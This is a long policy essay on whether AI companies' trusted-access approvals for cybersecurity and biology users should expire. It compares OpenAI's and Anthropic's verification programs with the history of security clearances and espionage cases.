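# Should an AI system's trust in a user expire?

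## What it means for an AI system to trust a user

An AI model that can find and exploit software flaws helps both the people who repair software and the people who break into it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, therefore refuse certain requests from ordinary users but answer them for people whose identity and work they have checked. This permission is called trusted access. Security professionals can apply for it and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so can life scientists. AI companies now have to decide how long trusted access should last, as governments have had to decide for security clearances, a similar permission they have long granted.

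Suppose a security researcher who works alone was admitted to OpenAI's trusted access program in the spring of 2026. In November she asks for a working exploit against a known flaw in React Server Components, software behind many websites, to confirm that a client's patch holds. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates how her status could change the response. On its default settings, GPT‑5.5 refused a similar request and offered alternatives such as a version scanner and detection rules. Under trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, and instructions.

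By November, OpenAI has to go on the identity check it did in the spring, its review at that time of what she said about her work, and half a year of use that set off no alarm. It doesn't know whether the client still employs her, whether she is the person at the keyboard, or what she means to do with the exploit. Probably nothing has changed, but that judgment rests on a check that is six months old.

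### Where the trust is held

Her status belongs to an account in a company's records. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user who had held trusted access since April describes opening a new personal account because the old one used a work email address that could not meet a new security requirement. The user reports that the identity check succeeded but the application still failed. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approval similarly does not carry over to a customer's other organization accounts. However, an administrator can add colleagues to an approved account without a new application, and the basic tier, Defense Access, has no default limit on their number. So a status that Anthropic granted after examining an organization and one applicant can cover people it has never examined.

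A chatbot's memory is a separate store. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists the user's role, projects and professional context among the things Claude keeps from earlier chats. For the researcher, that might be "penetration tester, two regular clients". But she supplied this herself and can edit it at any time, and Claude never saves government ID numbers or criminal history, even on request. Memory therefore leaves out much of what a background check would cover. OpenAI makes limited safety use of context in rare, high-risk situations, but its *Memory in ChatGPT* describes that as separate from memory. Neither company presents memory as a way to get restricted cyber help. Memory may still have a small effect, since a model with "penetration tester" in its context is presumably more likely to comply with an ambiguous request.

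AI companies already treat memories of a user as liable to go out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, acknowledges that saved memories go stale and eventually become wrong. Its example is a user who once mentioned being in Singapore and still gets suggestions for Singapore takeaways long after returning home. The new system revises the entry when the trip ends. A job the user mentioned in the same chat would also go out of date, but there would be no return date to show when.

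AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, also store trust as standing permissions. Here the user trusts the agent, which then acts with the user's authority. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a user can answer a permission request with "don't ask again". According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, that answer lasts until the end of the session for file edits, and permanently, within one project, for typed commands. Anthropic limits a saved rule to what the prompt named, which is sensible but doesn't fully solve the problem, because what the name refers to can change. A saved rule for `npm test` lets the agent run whatever the project's test script contains, and a colleague may later rewrite that script.

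NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by staff of the US standards agency, warns that constant permission requests teach people to click "allow" without thinking. NIST has not settled how long an agent's credentials should last. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks the public whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task.

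Of these stores, the account status is where expiry matters most, because it alone unlocks help that ordinary users cannot get.

### What the trust is evidence of

OpenAI wrote in its May post that it needed to be more certain of who the user is, which systems they are targeting, and whether they have permission to work on those systems before it could responsibly widen access. These are separate facts that go out of date at different rates.

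Of the things a system trusts about a user, identity changes most slowly. The researcher will be the same person in ten years, but the proof of who they are can go out of date, because people change their names and passports expire. OpenAI's *API organization verification* requires an unexpired ID, so a document that was accepted in May can be rejected in November although its holder is the same. A proof can also turn out to have been weak from the start. OpenAI found a technical fault in its own verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologized, and told those users to apply again.

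Control of an account can change in an afternoon if a thief steals the user's login or the user lends it to a friend. Security people call the theft account takeover, but here the term covers any use of a trusted account by someone other than the person the company checked. The passport check still applies to the user, but not to whoever is typing. The problem is worst with API keys, strings of characters that let a program call a model without anyone logging in. NIST points out that such a key does not prove identity, because anyone who gets hold of it can use it. To limit these risks, OpenAI can suspend access when an account's security settings fall short, even if the user remains identity-verified. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys in that tier.

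The researcher's authorization can also change. If her client ended the contract in August, the exploit she asks for in November targets a system she no longer has the right to test, even though her name and laptop are the same. OpenAI limits trusted users to systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and such permission often covers only set dates, such as two weeks in June. Approving her in May therefore couldn't establish whether she may attack a particular server in November. At best, it was evidence that she is the kind of professional who gets permission first. Anthropic asks in-house teams applying for its Red Team tier, which covers simulated attacks, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It asks small testing firms without formal credentials for, among other things, a work document or client reference from the last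 twelve months. Anthropic therefore doesn't accept old evidence of work from these firms when they apply, which raises the question of how it should regard the same evidence two years after admitting them.

Intent is the hardest of the four to verify because no document certifies it. A company can only infer it from the rest, such as a real name, a plausible job and an application with nothing alarming in it. Intent can also change without an outsider noticing, for example because of debt or a grievance that has been building for a year. OpenAI requires trusted users to accept a cyber abuse policy that lists malicious intent separately from missing authorization. The policy is right to separate them, because an insider who uses authorized access to cause harm may have a valid ID, sole control of the account and a current contract.

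### When the model changes and the user does not

An approval can go out of date even if nothing about the user changes. In May, OpenAI judged what the researcher might do with GPT‑5.5. If her approval carried over to each new release, it would give her access to capabilities that OpenAI hadn't considered when it judged her. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes stricter access controls for more capable models, so that weaker models stay broadly available while stronger ones may require registration, identity verification and monitoring. On that view, a much stronger model is a reason to reassess the user, however well she has behaved.

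OpenAI and Anthropic have handled this differently. In June OpenAI described ordinary trusted access as covering GPT‑5.5. By November individuals could apply for a tier called Daybreak Blue, which extended reduced refusals to some later models, including GPT‑6 Sol, but not to GPT‑6.2 Astra or GPT‑6.2 Sol. Those require a higher tier, Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for. In the October text of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic told existing members that they would move to the relevant tier for its newest models without applying again. This spares legitimate users some paperwork, but it also relies more on the original approval, unless Anthropic does substantial new checks when it assigns the tiers.

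### The terms

Expiry means that trusted status ends because time has passed. If OpenAI's approvals lasted a year, the researcher's would end next spring however she had behaved. Revocation means that the company withdraws the status because of something she did or it learned about her. The accounts that OpenAI cut off because of its own technical fault fit neither definition well, since those users had done nothing to cause it and no time limit had passed.

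Re-verification means repeating some or all of the checks the company made when it first granted trust. An event trigger is a change that prompts a new check regardless of the date, such as a new job, a new device, or a more capable model. For example, OpenAI can withdraw an individual's approval if the account no longer has a qualifying hardware security key, and the user must then verify their identity again.

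Revocation and event triggers both work only if the company learns that something has changed. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving cyber defenders an advantage through better access to AI, divides the technical controls into identity and authentication, limits on what the model will do, and monitoring of use. Revocation relies heavily on monitoring. The main advantage of expiry is that it works even when the company learns nothing new.

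The hazard rate is the chance per year that a person who has been trustworthy so far stops being so. At a rate of one in a thousand, ten out of ten thousand trustworthy users would become untrustworthy within a year. Detection probability is the chance that a check catches a user who has become untrustworthy, and it depends on what the check looks at. Asking for a passport and a selfie may well expose a stranger using the researcher's account, but if the researcher herself has become untrustworthy, she will pass as easily as she did in May. A false positive is a legitimate user whom a check flags or rejects. The forum user with the new account appears to be one, if the story is accurate.

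Combining these quantities into a sensible interval between checks takes a separate calculation. We first need to address the natural objection to expiry, which is that years of good conduct should count for something.

### How much a clean record proves

They do, but they count much more against one of two worries than the other. The researcher might have been dishonest in May, or she might have been honest then and become dishonest later.

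A clean record is strong evidence that a user wasn't dishonest from the start, because bad actors tend to give themselves away. In an invented example, one approved applicant in a hundred has bad intentions, and each such person has a 20 percent chance per month of doing something the company notices. After six clean months, the chance that a given user has bad intentions has fallen from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 380. After twelve, it is about 1 in 1,440.

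A clean record may be only weak evidence that an honest user won't turn later. If every honest user had the same constant hazard rate, the risk would be the same in the sixth year as in the first, even after five clean years. In practice, hazard rates differ. Users with high rates are more likely to turn and drop out of the pool, so those who remain are somewhat safer on average, but the effect can be small. Suppose that nine users in ten have a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year and the tenth has a rate of 2 percent. The average is 0.29 percent. After five clean years, even if the company notices everyone who turns, the average among those who remain is still about 0.27 percent. It falls so little because about nine in ten of the risky users also have clean records.

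Both calculations overstate how much a clean record shows. A patient attacker who is saving the access for one large operation will deliberately keep a spotless history, so the 20 percent a month does not apply to that person. The history also belongs to the account, so anyone who steals the account gets its history too. And conduct with GPT‑5.5 is evidence only of how someone uses GPT‑5.5, while its successors may be much more tempting to misuse.

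### The question

Should a user's trusted status lapse when there has been no adverse event, meaning no misuse, no alert, and no report from an employer or client? If so, which part of it should lapse? A user could lose part of that status and keep the rest. For example, a company could require the hardware key at every login, ask twice a year whether the user still has the same job, and never ask for the passport again.

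The case for expiry is strongest when the company would not otherwise learn of a change. If it would, a review triggered by the change deals with it sooner and bothers fewer people. But expiry only helps if the new check can detect the change, and it is doubtful that a check can detect a change in intent. A user who has become malicious could photograph her passport again when her trusted status expires and have it restored within days.

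## How AI companies grant, limit and withdraw trusted access

In OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity programs, a user who passes the checks keeps trusted status until the company withdraws it or the user stops meeting a condition, such as having the right kind of security key. Neither company publishes an end date for trusted status, but some things attached to it do expire, and API keys expire soonest.

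### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI first called its program Trusted Access for Cyber and now mostly uses the name Daybreak. It launched Daybreak in May 2026 and added two tiers, Blue and Red, on August 10, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware or checking that a patch works. Red is for developing exploits and for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission.

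The researcher works alone, so she can apply only for Blue. She must be at least 18 and on an eligible paid plan, and OpenAI doesn't offer the program in every region. She must first secure her account by registering two ways of signing in, at least one of them a physical security key, storing recovery keys somewhere private, and signing in again. The verification company Persona then checks her identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes this step as a government ID check, "know your customer" checks of the kind banks do, and other signals such as the health of her device. Each person can verify only one account with OpenAI, which may be why the forum user who opened a second one had trouble. Passing doesn't guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the risk, what she wants the access for, and how much she could contribute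 to security more widely.

Organizations apply through a different process. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes an intake form, a "know your business" check by Persona, and OpenAI's own review of whether the applicant is eligible and suitable. After approval, the organization's administrators decide which employees get access, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, may never have checked the person who sends the request. For Red, OpenAI also requires single sign-on, which makes employees log in through their employer's system. If the employer promptly closes the login of someone who leaves, that person also loses trusted access.

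Red also gives access to models built for security work. Every Red organization can use GPT‑5.6 Cyber, but GPT‑6 Cyber requires another approval. By default, its API accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. For organizations in both tiers, the relaxed safeguards are off by default. An administrator has to enable them, and an employee who signs in to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, with a ChatGPT account must then turn them on before sending a request. This makes a forgotten approval a little less dangerous, although it would not stop a thief who is already inside the account from turning them on.

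OpenAI forbids members to resell the access, build it into a product or pass it on to customers. It also bars organizations from using the access to sell security services to outsiders. It's unclear whether that rule would stop a lone consultant like the researcher, whose client has authorized the test but is paying for it.

OpenAI's other safeguards still apply after approval. Its systems can block a trusted member's request, slow it down or pass it to a fallback model, and the model can refuse it. Daybreak doesn't change an organization's data settings either. An organization that wants zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or the model's answers, has to arrange it separately. To use GPT‑6 Cyber with zero data retention, it generally also needs a setup that OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

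On February 1, 2027, OpenAI will remove the preview version of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber from its API. This is the clearest end date in Daybreak, but it applies to the model and doesn't change customers' approval. Customers who still use the preview will have to move to another model that their approval covers.

### A new condition on old trust

In 2026 OpenAI also changed its requirements for individual members it had already admitted. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced on April 30 that individuals using OpenAI's most capable and permissive cyber models would have to turn on a stricter account setting from June 1. The setting disables passwords and requires physical security keys or passkeys, which are cryptographic credentials stored on a device or in a password manager. At that point, OpenAI accepted passkeys held in software.

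By July, members of OpenAI's trusted access program now had until September 1 to add a hardware-backed passkey, Biometric Update reported, and anyone who didn't would return to standard access. OpenAI's August help pages gave the same date, but the company later listed the deadline as October 1.

The security key protects well against remote account takeover. It holds a secret that nobody can copy off the device, so a stolen password is useless without the key. When the user registers the key, OpenAI checks signed information identifying its model. The key provides no information about the user's clients or intentions.

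Members who joined in April and July had the same deadline, so the rule did not make trust expire with age. Members who added the key in time kept their status without proving anything else again, while those who missed the deadline had to repeat the identity check and pass another review to regain their status.

However, the rule would have worked much like expiry for members who had stopped using their accounts. Someone who had changed careers and ignored the reminders would have lost trusted status on the deadline. The rule probably removed trusted status from some dormant accounts, which are attractive to thieves because nobody is watching them.

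The paid plan has a similar effect, because OpenAI can withdraw the status if a member's plan no longer qualifies. A researcher who cancels her subscription may therefore lose her trusted access. This is only a rough test of inactivity, since many people keep paying for subscriptions they have forgotten about. OpenAI's instructions call for another identity check after a security lapse but not after a lapse in the plan.

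### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October, Anthropic's program had a single level of access. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email dated September 2 and published by its recipient, lifts the default blocks on work such as basic penetration testing for one organization's account. The exemption covers only the uses the applicant had described, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or revoke it if the activity goes beyond them. The email gives no end date.

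The program now has three tiers. In the table, the time for a decision is Anthropic's target.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Users allowed | Time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Penetration testing, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
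| Specialized Access | Organizations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | 25 | No target |

An individual who applies to Anthropic shows a physical government ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie on Anthropic's behalf. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant in depth.

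The age of the evidence also matters for Red Team applicants other than small testing firms. An in-house team can show a current security certificate or at least twelve months of running a paid bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. A testing firm can show a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. But Anthropic's published rules set no date for showing any of this evidence again. Security certificates run for a fixed term, so a team could still have Red Team Access after the certificate that helped it get in has lapsed.

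Much of the rest is attestation, meaning the organization declares something to be true. Red Team applicants attest that they do background checks on staff and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic's help page doesn't specify how recent the checks must be, so an employer that screened a tester once, eight years ago, could probably make the declaration honestly.

Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference in every tier. Approval covers work on the member's own systems and independent bug bounty research. Work for clients needs a separate approval for each service, so an ordinary Defense Access approval would not cover the researcher's test of her client's patch.

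Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI about keeping records. To watch for misuse, it requires data retention from everyone in the program except organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. By default, it also requires that people be able to review what its automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support such reviews, so Anthropic restricts the program there to exempt customers. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers who use models that Anthropic designates as "Covered Models" agree to retention and safety reviews even if they had negotiated zero retention before. These records matter for revocation because a company that has kept six months of a user's requests has a better chance of seeing a pattern of misuse when each request looks innocent on its own.

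Anthropic enforces some limits automatically. In Red Team and Specialized Access, an organization can add only people on the team it named in its application, and every administrator counts toward the headcount limit. If the organization exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within it. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes a similar rule for security settings. A workspace that fails a requirement becomes inactive, and the administrator can see which requirement it failed and fix the problem. This is milder than OpenAI's response to a missing security key.

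When Anthropic introduced the tiers, it let existing members keep the models they already had under the old terms and security requirements. It also moved members of Project Glasswing, its earlier program for organizations that secure critical software, into Specialized Access without a new approval "for current models". That wording allows for a new review when a stronger model comes out but doesn't commit Anthropic to one. OpenAI, by contrast, applied its key requirement to both existing and new individual members.

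Anthropic also lets people get some of the benefit of a powerful model without trusting them with direct access to it. Since August, customers on its Enterprise plan have been able to run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans the customer's own code and returns findings and suggested patches. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this approach by arguing that misuse is most likely when a user can access and steer the model directly, and much less likely when the user receives only a specific output. A customer who needs only a patch doesn't need trusted status, so Anthropic doesn't have to decide when that status should expire.

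### Seven-day keys

Anthropic limits API keys in Defense Access to seven days, the shortest published lifetime in either program. A stolen key with no end date would work until somebody noticed the theft, while a seven-day key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average, and never for more than seven.

From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will not accept API keys in Anthropic's developer console, and workspaces with Red Team or Specialized Access must already have them turned off. Anthropic recommends using Workload Identity Federation instead. A program authenticates through an identity system the customer already runs and receives a temporary token, so there is no long-lived secret for an employee to leave in a file.

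Sign-in sessions also expire. OpenAI shortens them for members who use its stricter account setting, to limit what someone can do with a stolen laptop or a session left open. Its announcement doesn't give the new length.

These limits work well against theft because they are little trouble for an honest user. After the initial setup, software can replace a key every week without anyone filling in a form. But because the replacement is automatic, it provides no information about the person. If the researcher's employer forgot to remove her from a workspace after she left, she could keep creating valid keys every seven days.

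### Renewal, inactivity and changes of job

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum, the contract that organizations accept when they join the program, had no renewal date and no rule about unused access as of August 2026. OpenAI also doesn't list the age of an approval among the reasons individual members can lose access. Anthropic's public terms and help pages contain no renewal or inactivity clause either, but Anthropic shows applicants further program terms before they join, and those could include one.

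OpenAI relies on customers to report changes in their circumstances. An organization must notify OpenAI of any material change to what it wrote on the intake form, and failing to do so is a material breach of the contract. It must also limit access to staff with a valid need for it, and immediately report any unauthorized use that it discovers or reasonably suspects. Together, these duties nearly amount to a change-of-role clause. If an employee moves from the security team to sales, they no longer have a valid need for access, and the employer should remove it.

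This arrangement puts the duty to report on the party most likely to know, since an employer learns of a resignation long before OpenAI could. But it works only if somebody at the company remembers a form from a year ago. It also doesn't help if the organization itself has something to hide. For example, a firm that had started selling exploits to criminals would be unlikely to tell OpenAI.

Both companies can act without waiting for a report. OpenAI can suspend or end an organization's access at its sole discretion, or demand more documents before letting it continue. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says applicants must be willing to provide more information both before and after they get access. OpenAI can therefore re-verify an organization at any time, but it hasn't published a schedule for doing so.

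Because Anthropic limits members to approved uses, it can notice some changes of role from what a member does. If an organization applied for access to analyze malware and then began developing exploits, its activity would no longer match its application, and Anthropic could narrow or withdraw its access. But if a penetration tester leaves a bank for a criminal group and keeps using the same account, the requests may look the same as before.

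Some of Anthropic's reasons for rejecting an organization can also arise after it has been approved. Anthropic considers the legal environment an applicant works in and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A small testing firm could pass on both counts when it applies and later be bought by a military contractor. Anthropic can review an approval at any time, but it hasn't said that a sale would prompt a review.

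### Biology

OpenAI also runs a trusted access program for biology, which is open only to organizations. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks applicants for proof of identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and for a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Approved organizations can use OpenAI's general models for legitimate life sciences work. Eligible businesses and academic labs at US universities apply separately for the more specialized biology model described in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

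The biology terms focus more on insider threats than the cyber terms do. They cover channels for reporting misconduct, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. As an example of a basic control, they list periodic access reviews, in which an organization checks whether each user still needs access. They also require the customer to notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorized access.

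A periodic access review is the closest thing to scheduled re-verification in either company's published rules. The customer carries out the review, and OpenAI doesn't say how often. The organization's own approval has no stated end date. OpenAI can request more documents "throughout the access period", but it doesn't say how long that period lasts.

Trust doesn't carry over between cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place at every tier of cyber approval, so a penetration tester with Specialized Access gets the same answers about dangerous pathogens as anyone else. This seems sensible, since the tester was vetted for security work.

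### What a user's own word is worth

Anyone can type "I am a penetration tester and the client has approved this" into a chat, so checking passports would serve little purpose if that claim alone were enough to get an exploit from the model. In these programs the company evaluates such claims once, on the application form, and attaches the result to an account.

OpenAI suggests that newly approved organizations confirm their access works by asking for a React exploit like the researcher's. The prompt contains nothing about who is asking or why, so the response depends mainly on the account, the model and the Daybreak setting.

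A user's messages still have some influence. OpenAI lists ambiguity as one reason a trusted member's request may fail, so explaining the task might help in a borderline case. Stating a bad purpose has a stronger effect, because Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, whatever the member's tier. It makes sense to treat the two differently, since people have an obvious reason to invent a good purpose and almost no reason to invent a bad one.

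A job title stored in a chatbot's memory is also just the user's own word, so it deserves no more weight.

### Which parts of trust expire

The table covers the cybersecurity programs. "No stated date" means that the published rules set no time limit, but both companies can still withdraw access.

| Component of trust | How it is checked | Whether it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted status as a whole | Application and company review | No stated date |
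| Identity of an individual | Government ID, sometimes a selfie | No stated date; OpenAI repeats the check after a lapse in account security |
| Identity of an organization | Business registration and similar records | No stated date; organizations must report material changes to OpenAI |
| Job or type of work | Applicant's description; for Red Team Access, also outside evidence such as certifications or public listings | No stated date |
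| Permission to test a given system | Mostly the member's promise; in-house Red Team applicants confirm that someone approves each test in advance | When the system's owner says so; the programs set no date |
| Control of an individual's account | Hardware key at OpenAI; multi-factor sign-in at Anthropic | Sessions end and the user signs in again; OpenAI can withdraw the status if no valid key remains |
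| API keys in Defense Access | Anthropic's console checks their lifetime | Within seven days; not accepted from December 15, 2026 |
| Intent | No direct check; inferred from the application and from use | No stated date |
| Access to a particular model | Tier, sometimes with a separate approval | When the company retires the model, as with GPT‑5.5‑Cyber in OpenAI's API on February 1, 2027 |

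## When trusted insiders turn, and whether reviews caught them

The AI companies' programs are too new to show how often a user who deserved trust at first later stops deserving it. Governments have been trusting people with secrets for much longer.

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who spied or committed related offenses. Herbig wrote it for the US Defense Department's personnel security research center, using open sources such as press reports, court papers and biographies. Most of the 209 gave national security information to a foreign government. Others leaked to the press, like Edward Snowden, or illegally exported military technology. The table groups them by when they began.

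| | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40 or older at the start | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| Held no security clearance at the start | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Intercepted before passing anything on | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Active for less than a year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| Active for one to five years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Active for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

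Those who began after 1990 were mostly experienced adults. Only 16 percent were in their twenties, and none were younger. But we can infer little from their ages about how long anyone had trusted them, since a 45-year-old might have held a clearance since age 22 or for only a month.

About half of this group either failed at the first attempt or lasted less than a year, which limits what reviews at fixed intervals can do. The US government traditionally reinvestigated people with the highest clearances every five years. On that schedule, someone who spies for one year has a one in five chance of being reinvestigated in that time, and only the 18 percent who lasted five years or more would be certain to face a reinvestigation. A yearly check would have covered 51 percent at least once while they were active. Both shares would be lower in practice, because 43 percent held no clearance to review.

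Long spying careers seem to have become rarer, which Herbig finds heartening, but part of the decline is probably an illusion. She could count only people the authorities had found, and someone who started in 2012 could not have completed five years by 2015. Manuel Rocha, a former US ambassador to Bolivia who had secretly worked for Cuba for more than forty years, is missing from her data because the FBI didn't arrest him until December 2023.

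How a spy got started also affects how long the spying lasts. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* analyzed 148 American cases up to 1998. The authorities caught almost 40 percent of the volunteers in the act, but only 7 percent of the recruits. Recruits presumably lasted longer because experienced people guided them. If the same holds for AI, a company would find it harder to catch a trusted user working for a foreign government than one who misuses a model on impulse.

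Across all three periods, Herbig lists 62 people who had no clearance when they began. Twenty-one relied on an accomplice who had access, much as someone might use a friend's trusted account. Another twelve used secrets they remembered, or documents they had kept, from when they had access. Similarly, a user whose trusted status expires keeps any exploits that the model has already written for her.

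### How long after approval people turn

Knowing how many years usually pass between approval and the first offense would help in choosing an expiry date. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) offers a rough substitute, reporting how long 31 of the 61 military spies in the study had served before they first tried to spy. Sixteen had served for less than five years and fifteen for longer. Eleven of the 16 newer spies failed to pass on any information, compared with 5 of the other 15.

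These figures overstate the time since approval, because people usually get a clearance after joining the military. We also can't use them to calculate the yearly risk of turning without knowing how many people at each stage had access to secrets. Many recruits leave after a few years, so there were fewer long-serving members who could have turned. The yearly risk for each of them may therefore have been at least as high as for each newcomer.

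Insiders have turned at very different points in their careers. Edward Buchanan joined the Air Force in February 1985 and was offering to spy for East Germany by May, before his clearance had come through. James Wood, an Air Force sergeant, had served for about 15 years with a clean record when he arranged to meet Soviet contacts in 1973.

More recent leakers differ just as widely in how long they had access before leaking. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, received a Top Secret clearance in 2021 and began sharing classified information online around the start of 2022. Asif Rahman had worked for the CIA since 2016 when he leaked documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran in October 2024. If approval had expired every two years, Rahman would have faced several new checks before that leak, but Teixeira none before his first.

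Wood and Wiskoff found that 13 of the 117 spies they studied began spying only after leaving the job that had given them access. David Barnett resigned from the CIA in 1970 to start a business in Jakarta, fell heavily into debt, and offered his services to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence agency. The CIA took him back as a contract employee in 1979, while he was spying, and the authorities arrested him a year later.

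Few of these people seem to have sought access in order to abuse it. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) reaches this conclusion from 150 cases but gives no count. Fischer's *Espionage* describes Project Slammer, in which government researchers interviewed convicted spies. None of the 30 people they had interviewed by then had taken a position of trust intending to spy, and some had begun only years later.

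The interviews are fairly weak evidence. They covered only people who agreed to talk, and a prisoner might prefer to be seen as someone who went wrong under pressure. Herbig and Wiskoff add that the interviewers didn't ask everyone the same questions, one of several flaws that reduced the value of the results. Still, if most spies did turn after approval, checking people only at the start would miss most of them.

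### Spies who were never trustworthy

Expiry is meant for people who were trustworthy at first and then changed, but Ana Montes had agreed to spy for Cuba before she became an intelligence analyst. Her friend Marta Velazquez recruited her after they met as graduate students in 1984. The following March they traveled secretly to Cuba for training, which included practice with polygraphs, machines meant to detect lies. Montes became the top official on Cuba at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to the Cubans for 17 years. The FBI arrested her in September 2001.

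Kendall Myers and his wife, Gwendolyn, spied for Cuba for three decades. A Cuban official recruited them and told him to look for a job in Washington with access to secrets. He became a State Department analyst in 1985 with a Secret clearance, and later received a Top Secret one. He memorized information or took notes at work, and she transcribed the notes at home. In 2009 an FBI agent posing as a Cuban contact got them to talk about their spying, and the FBI arrested both.

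No later check could have found a change in Montes or Myers, because their intentions had been the same from the start. At best, it could have uncovered the original lie. But someone who prepared for the first check can prepare for the second, so repeating it adds little unless it has become harder to pass by lying. An AI company would have to catch such an applicant by screening better at the start or by monitoring what the person does with the model.

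Benjamin Bishop seems to have changed late in life. He was a retired Army lieutenant colonel working as a contractor at US Pacific Command in Hawaii. In June 2011, aged 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defense conference, and they became lovers. He took classified documents home to help answer her research questions and emailed her some of their contents. His clearance required him to report contacts with foreign citizens. He reported her but altered her name to look like a man's.

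An approval from 2010 could have been reasonable at the time, but having it expire after five years would probably not have caught Bishop. The authorities arrested him 21 months after the meeting. A review every five years would have had only about a 35 percent chance of falling within those months, and he could have lied to the reviewers as he had lied on the form. The duty to report foreign contacts was in effect a sensible event trigger, but it relied on him to report them truthfully, and by then he was lying.

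### Debts, divorces and other crises

A review might still catch someone like Bishop if it noticed the trouble that led to the offense. Herbig describes a common pattern in which a personal problem grows over months into a crisis, and then a smaller event pushes the person into acting. For example, someone going through a divorce may cope until one more lawyer's bill arrives.

She looked for such problems in the six months before each of the 209 people began. Money problems were the most common, with 68 people, or 33 percent, reportedly having trouble with debt. Twenty had marital problems, 20 had begun an affair, and 19 had separated or divorced. Seven had lost a relative or close friend. The same person may be counted more than once. Sixteen seem to have acted because of an immediate financial crisis, and 16 because of a conflict at work or with another person.

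Only 16 of the 209 spies had reportedly begun to behave very differently before they started spying. The true number could be higher, since newspapers rarely describe the private life of an obscure spy. But if 16 is even roughly right, most of these people would have seemed normal to a reviewer who met them shortly before they started spying.

These figures have no comparison group of loyal employees. In their smaller set of cases, Herbig and Wiskoff found that 27 percent had recently been through a life crisis such as a divorce or a death in the family. They acknowledge that most people go through ups and downs in any eight-month period. So we can't tell from these studies whether a crisis makes spying more likely.

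Even a real link would be hard to use, because known spies are so rare. In Herbig's data, 37 people with clearances began to spy between 1990 and 2015, or about 1.4 a year. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, about 2.1 million people held Defense Department clearances in 2000. Together these numbers imply that fewer than one in a million clearance holders began to spy each year, counting only the spies who were found.

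Suppose one clearance holder in ten has trouble with debt. A review that flagged them all would flag 210,000 people, and on these figures fewer than one of them a year would begin to spy. Debt also seems to be losing value as a warning sign, since money was a motive for 45 percent of those who began spying in the 1980s but only 28 percent of those who began later.

Trusted AI users could turn much more often than known spies did, so an AI company shouldn't assume a similarly low rate. A spy usually has to find a foreign buyer and risks many years in prison, while a trusted user could misuse a model alone, from home, against a target of their choice.

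### Reviews of people who were already spying

Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six people who received or kept a clearance while spying, and they describe the checks on four of them.

| Spy | Already spying for | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Clark | Ten years | Application for a clearance in 1986, Army review in 1992 | He lied about 20 years in radical and communist groups, received a Secret clearance, and kept it |
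| Clyde Conrad | About three years | Reinvestigation in 1978 | He kept his Top Secret clearance; investigators didn't question his apparent wealth or his habit of working late alone in the vault |
| David Boone | About two years | Reinvestigation in 1990 | Investigators noted his debts and revoked his access |
| James Hall | Part of a seven-year career | Two reinvestigations | He passed both, despite a lavish lifestyle and conflicting stories about how he paid for it |

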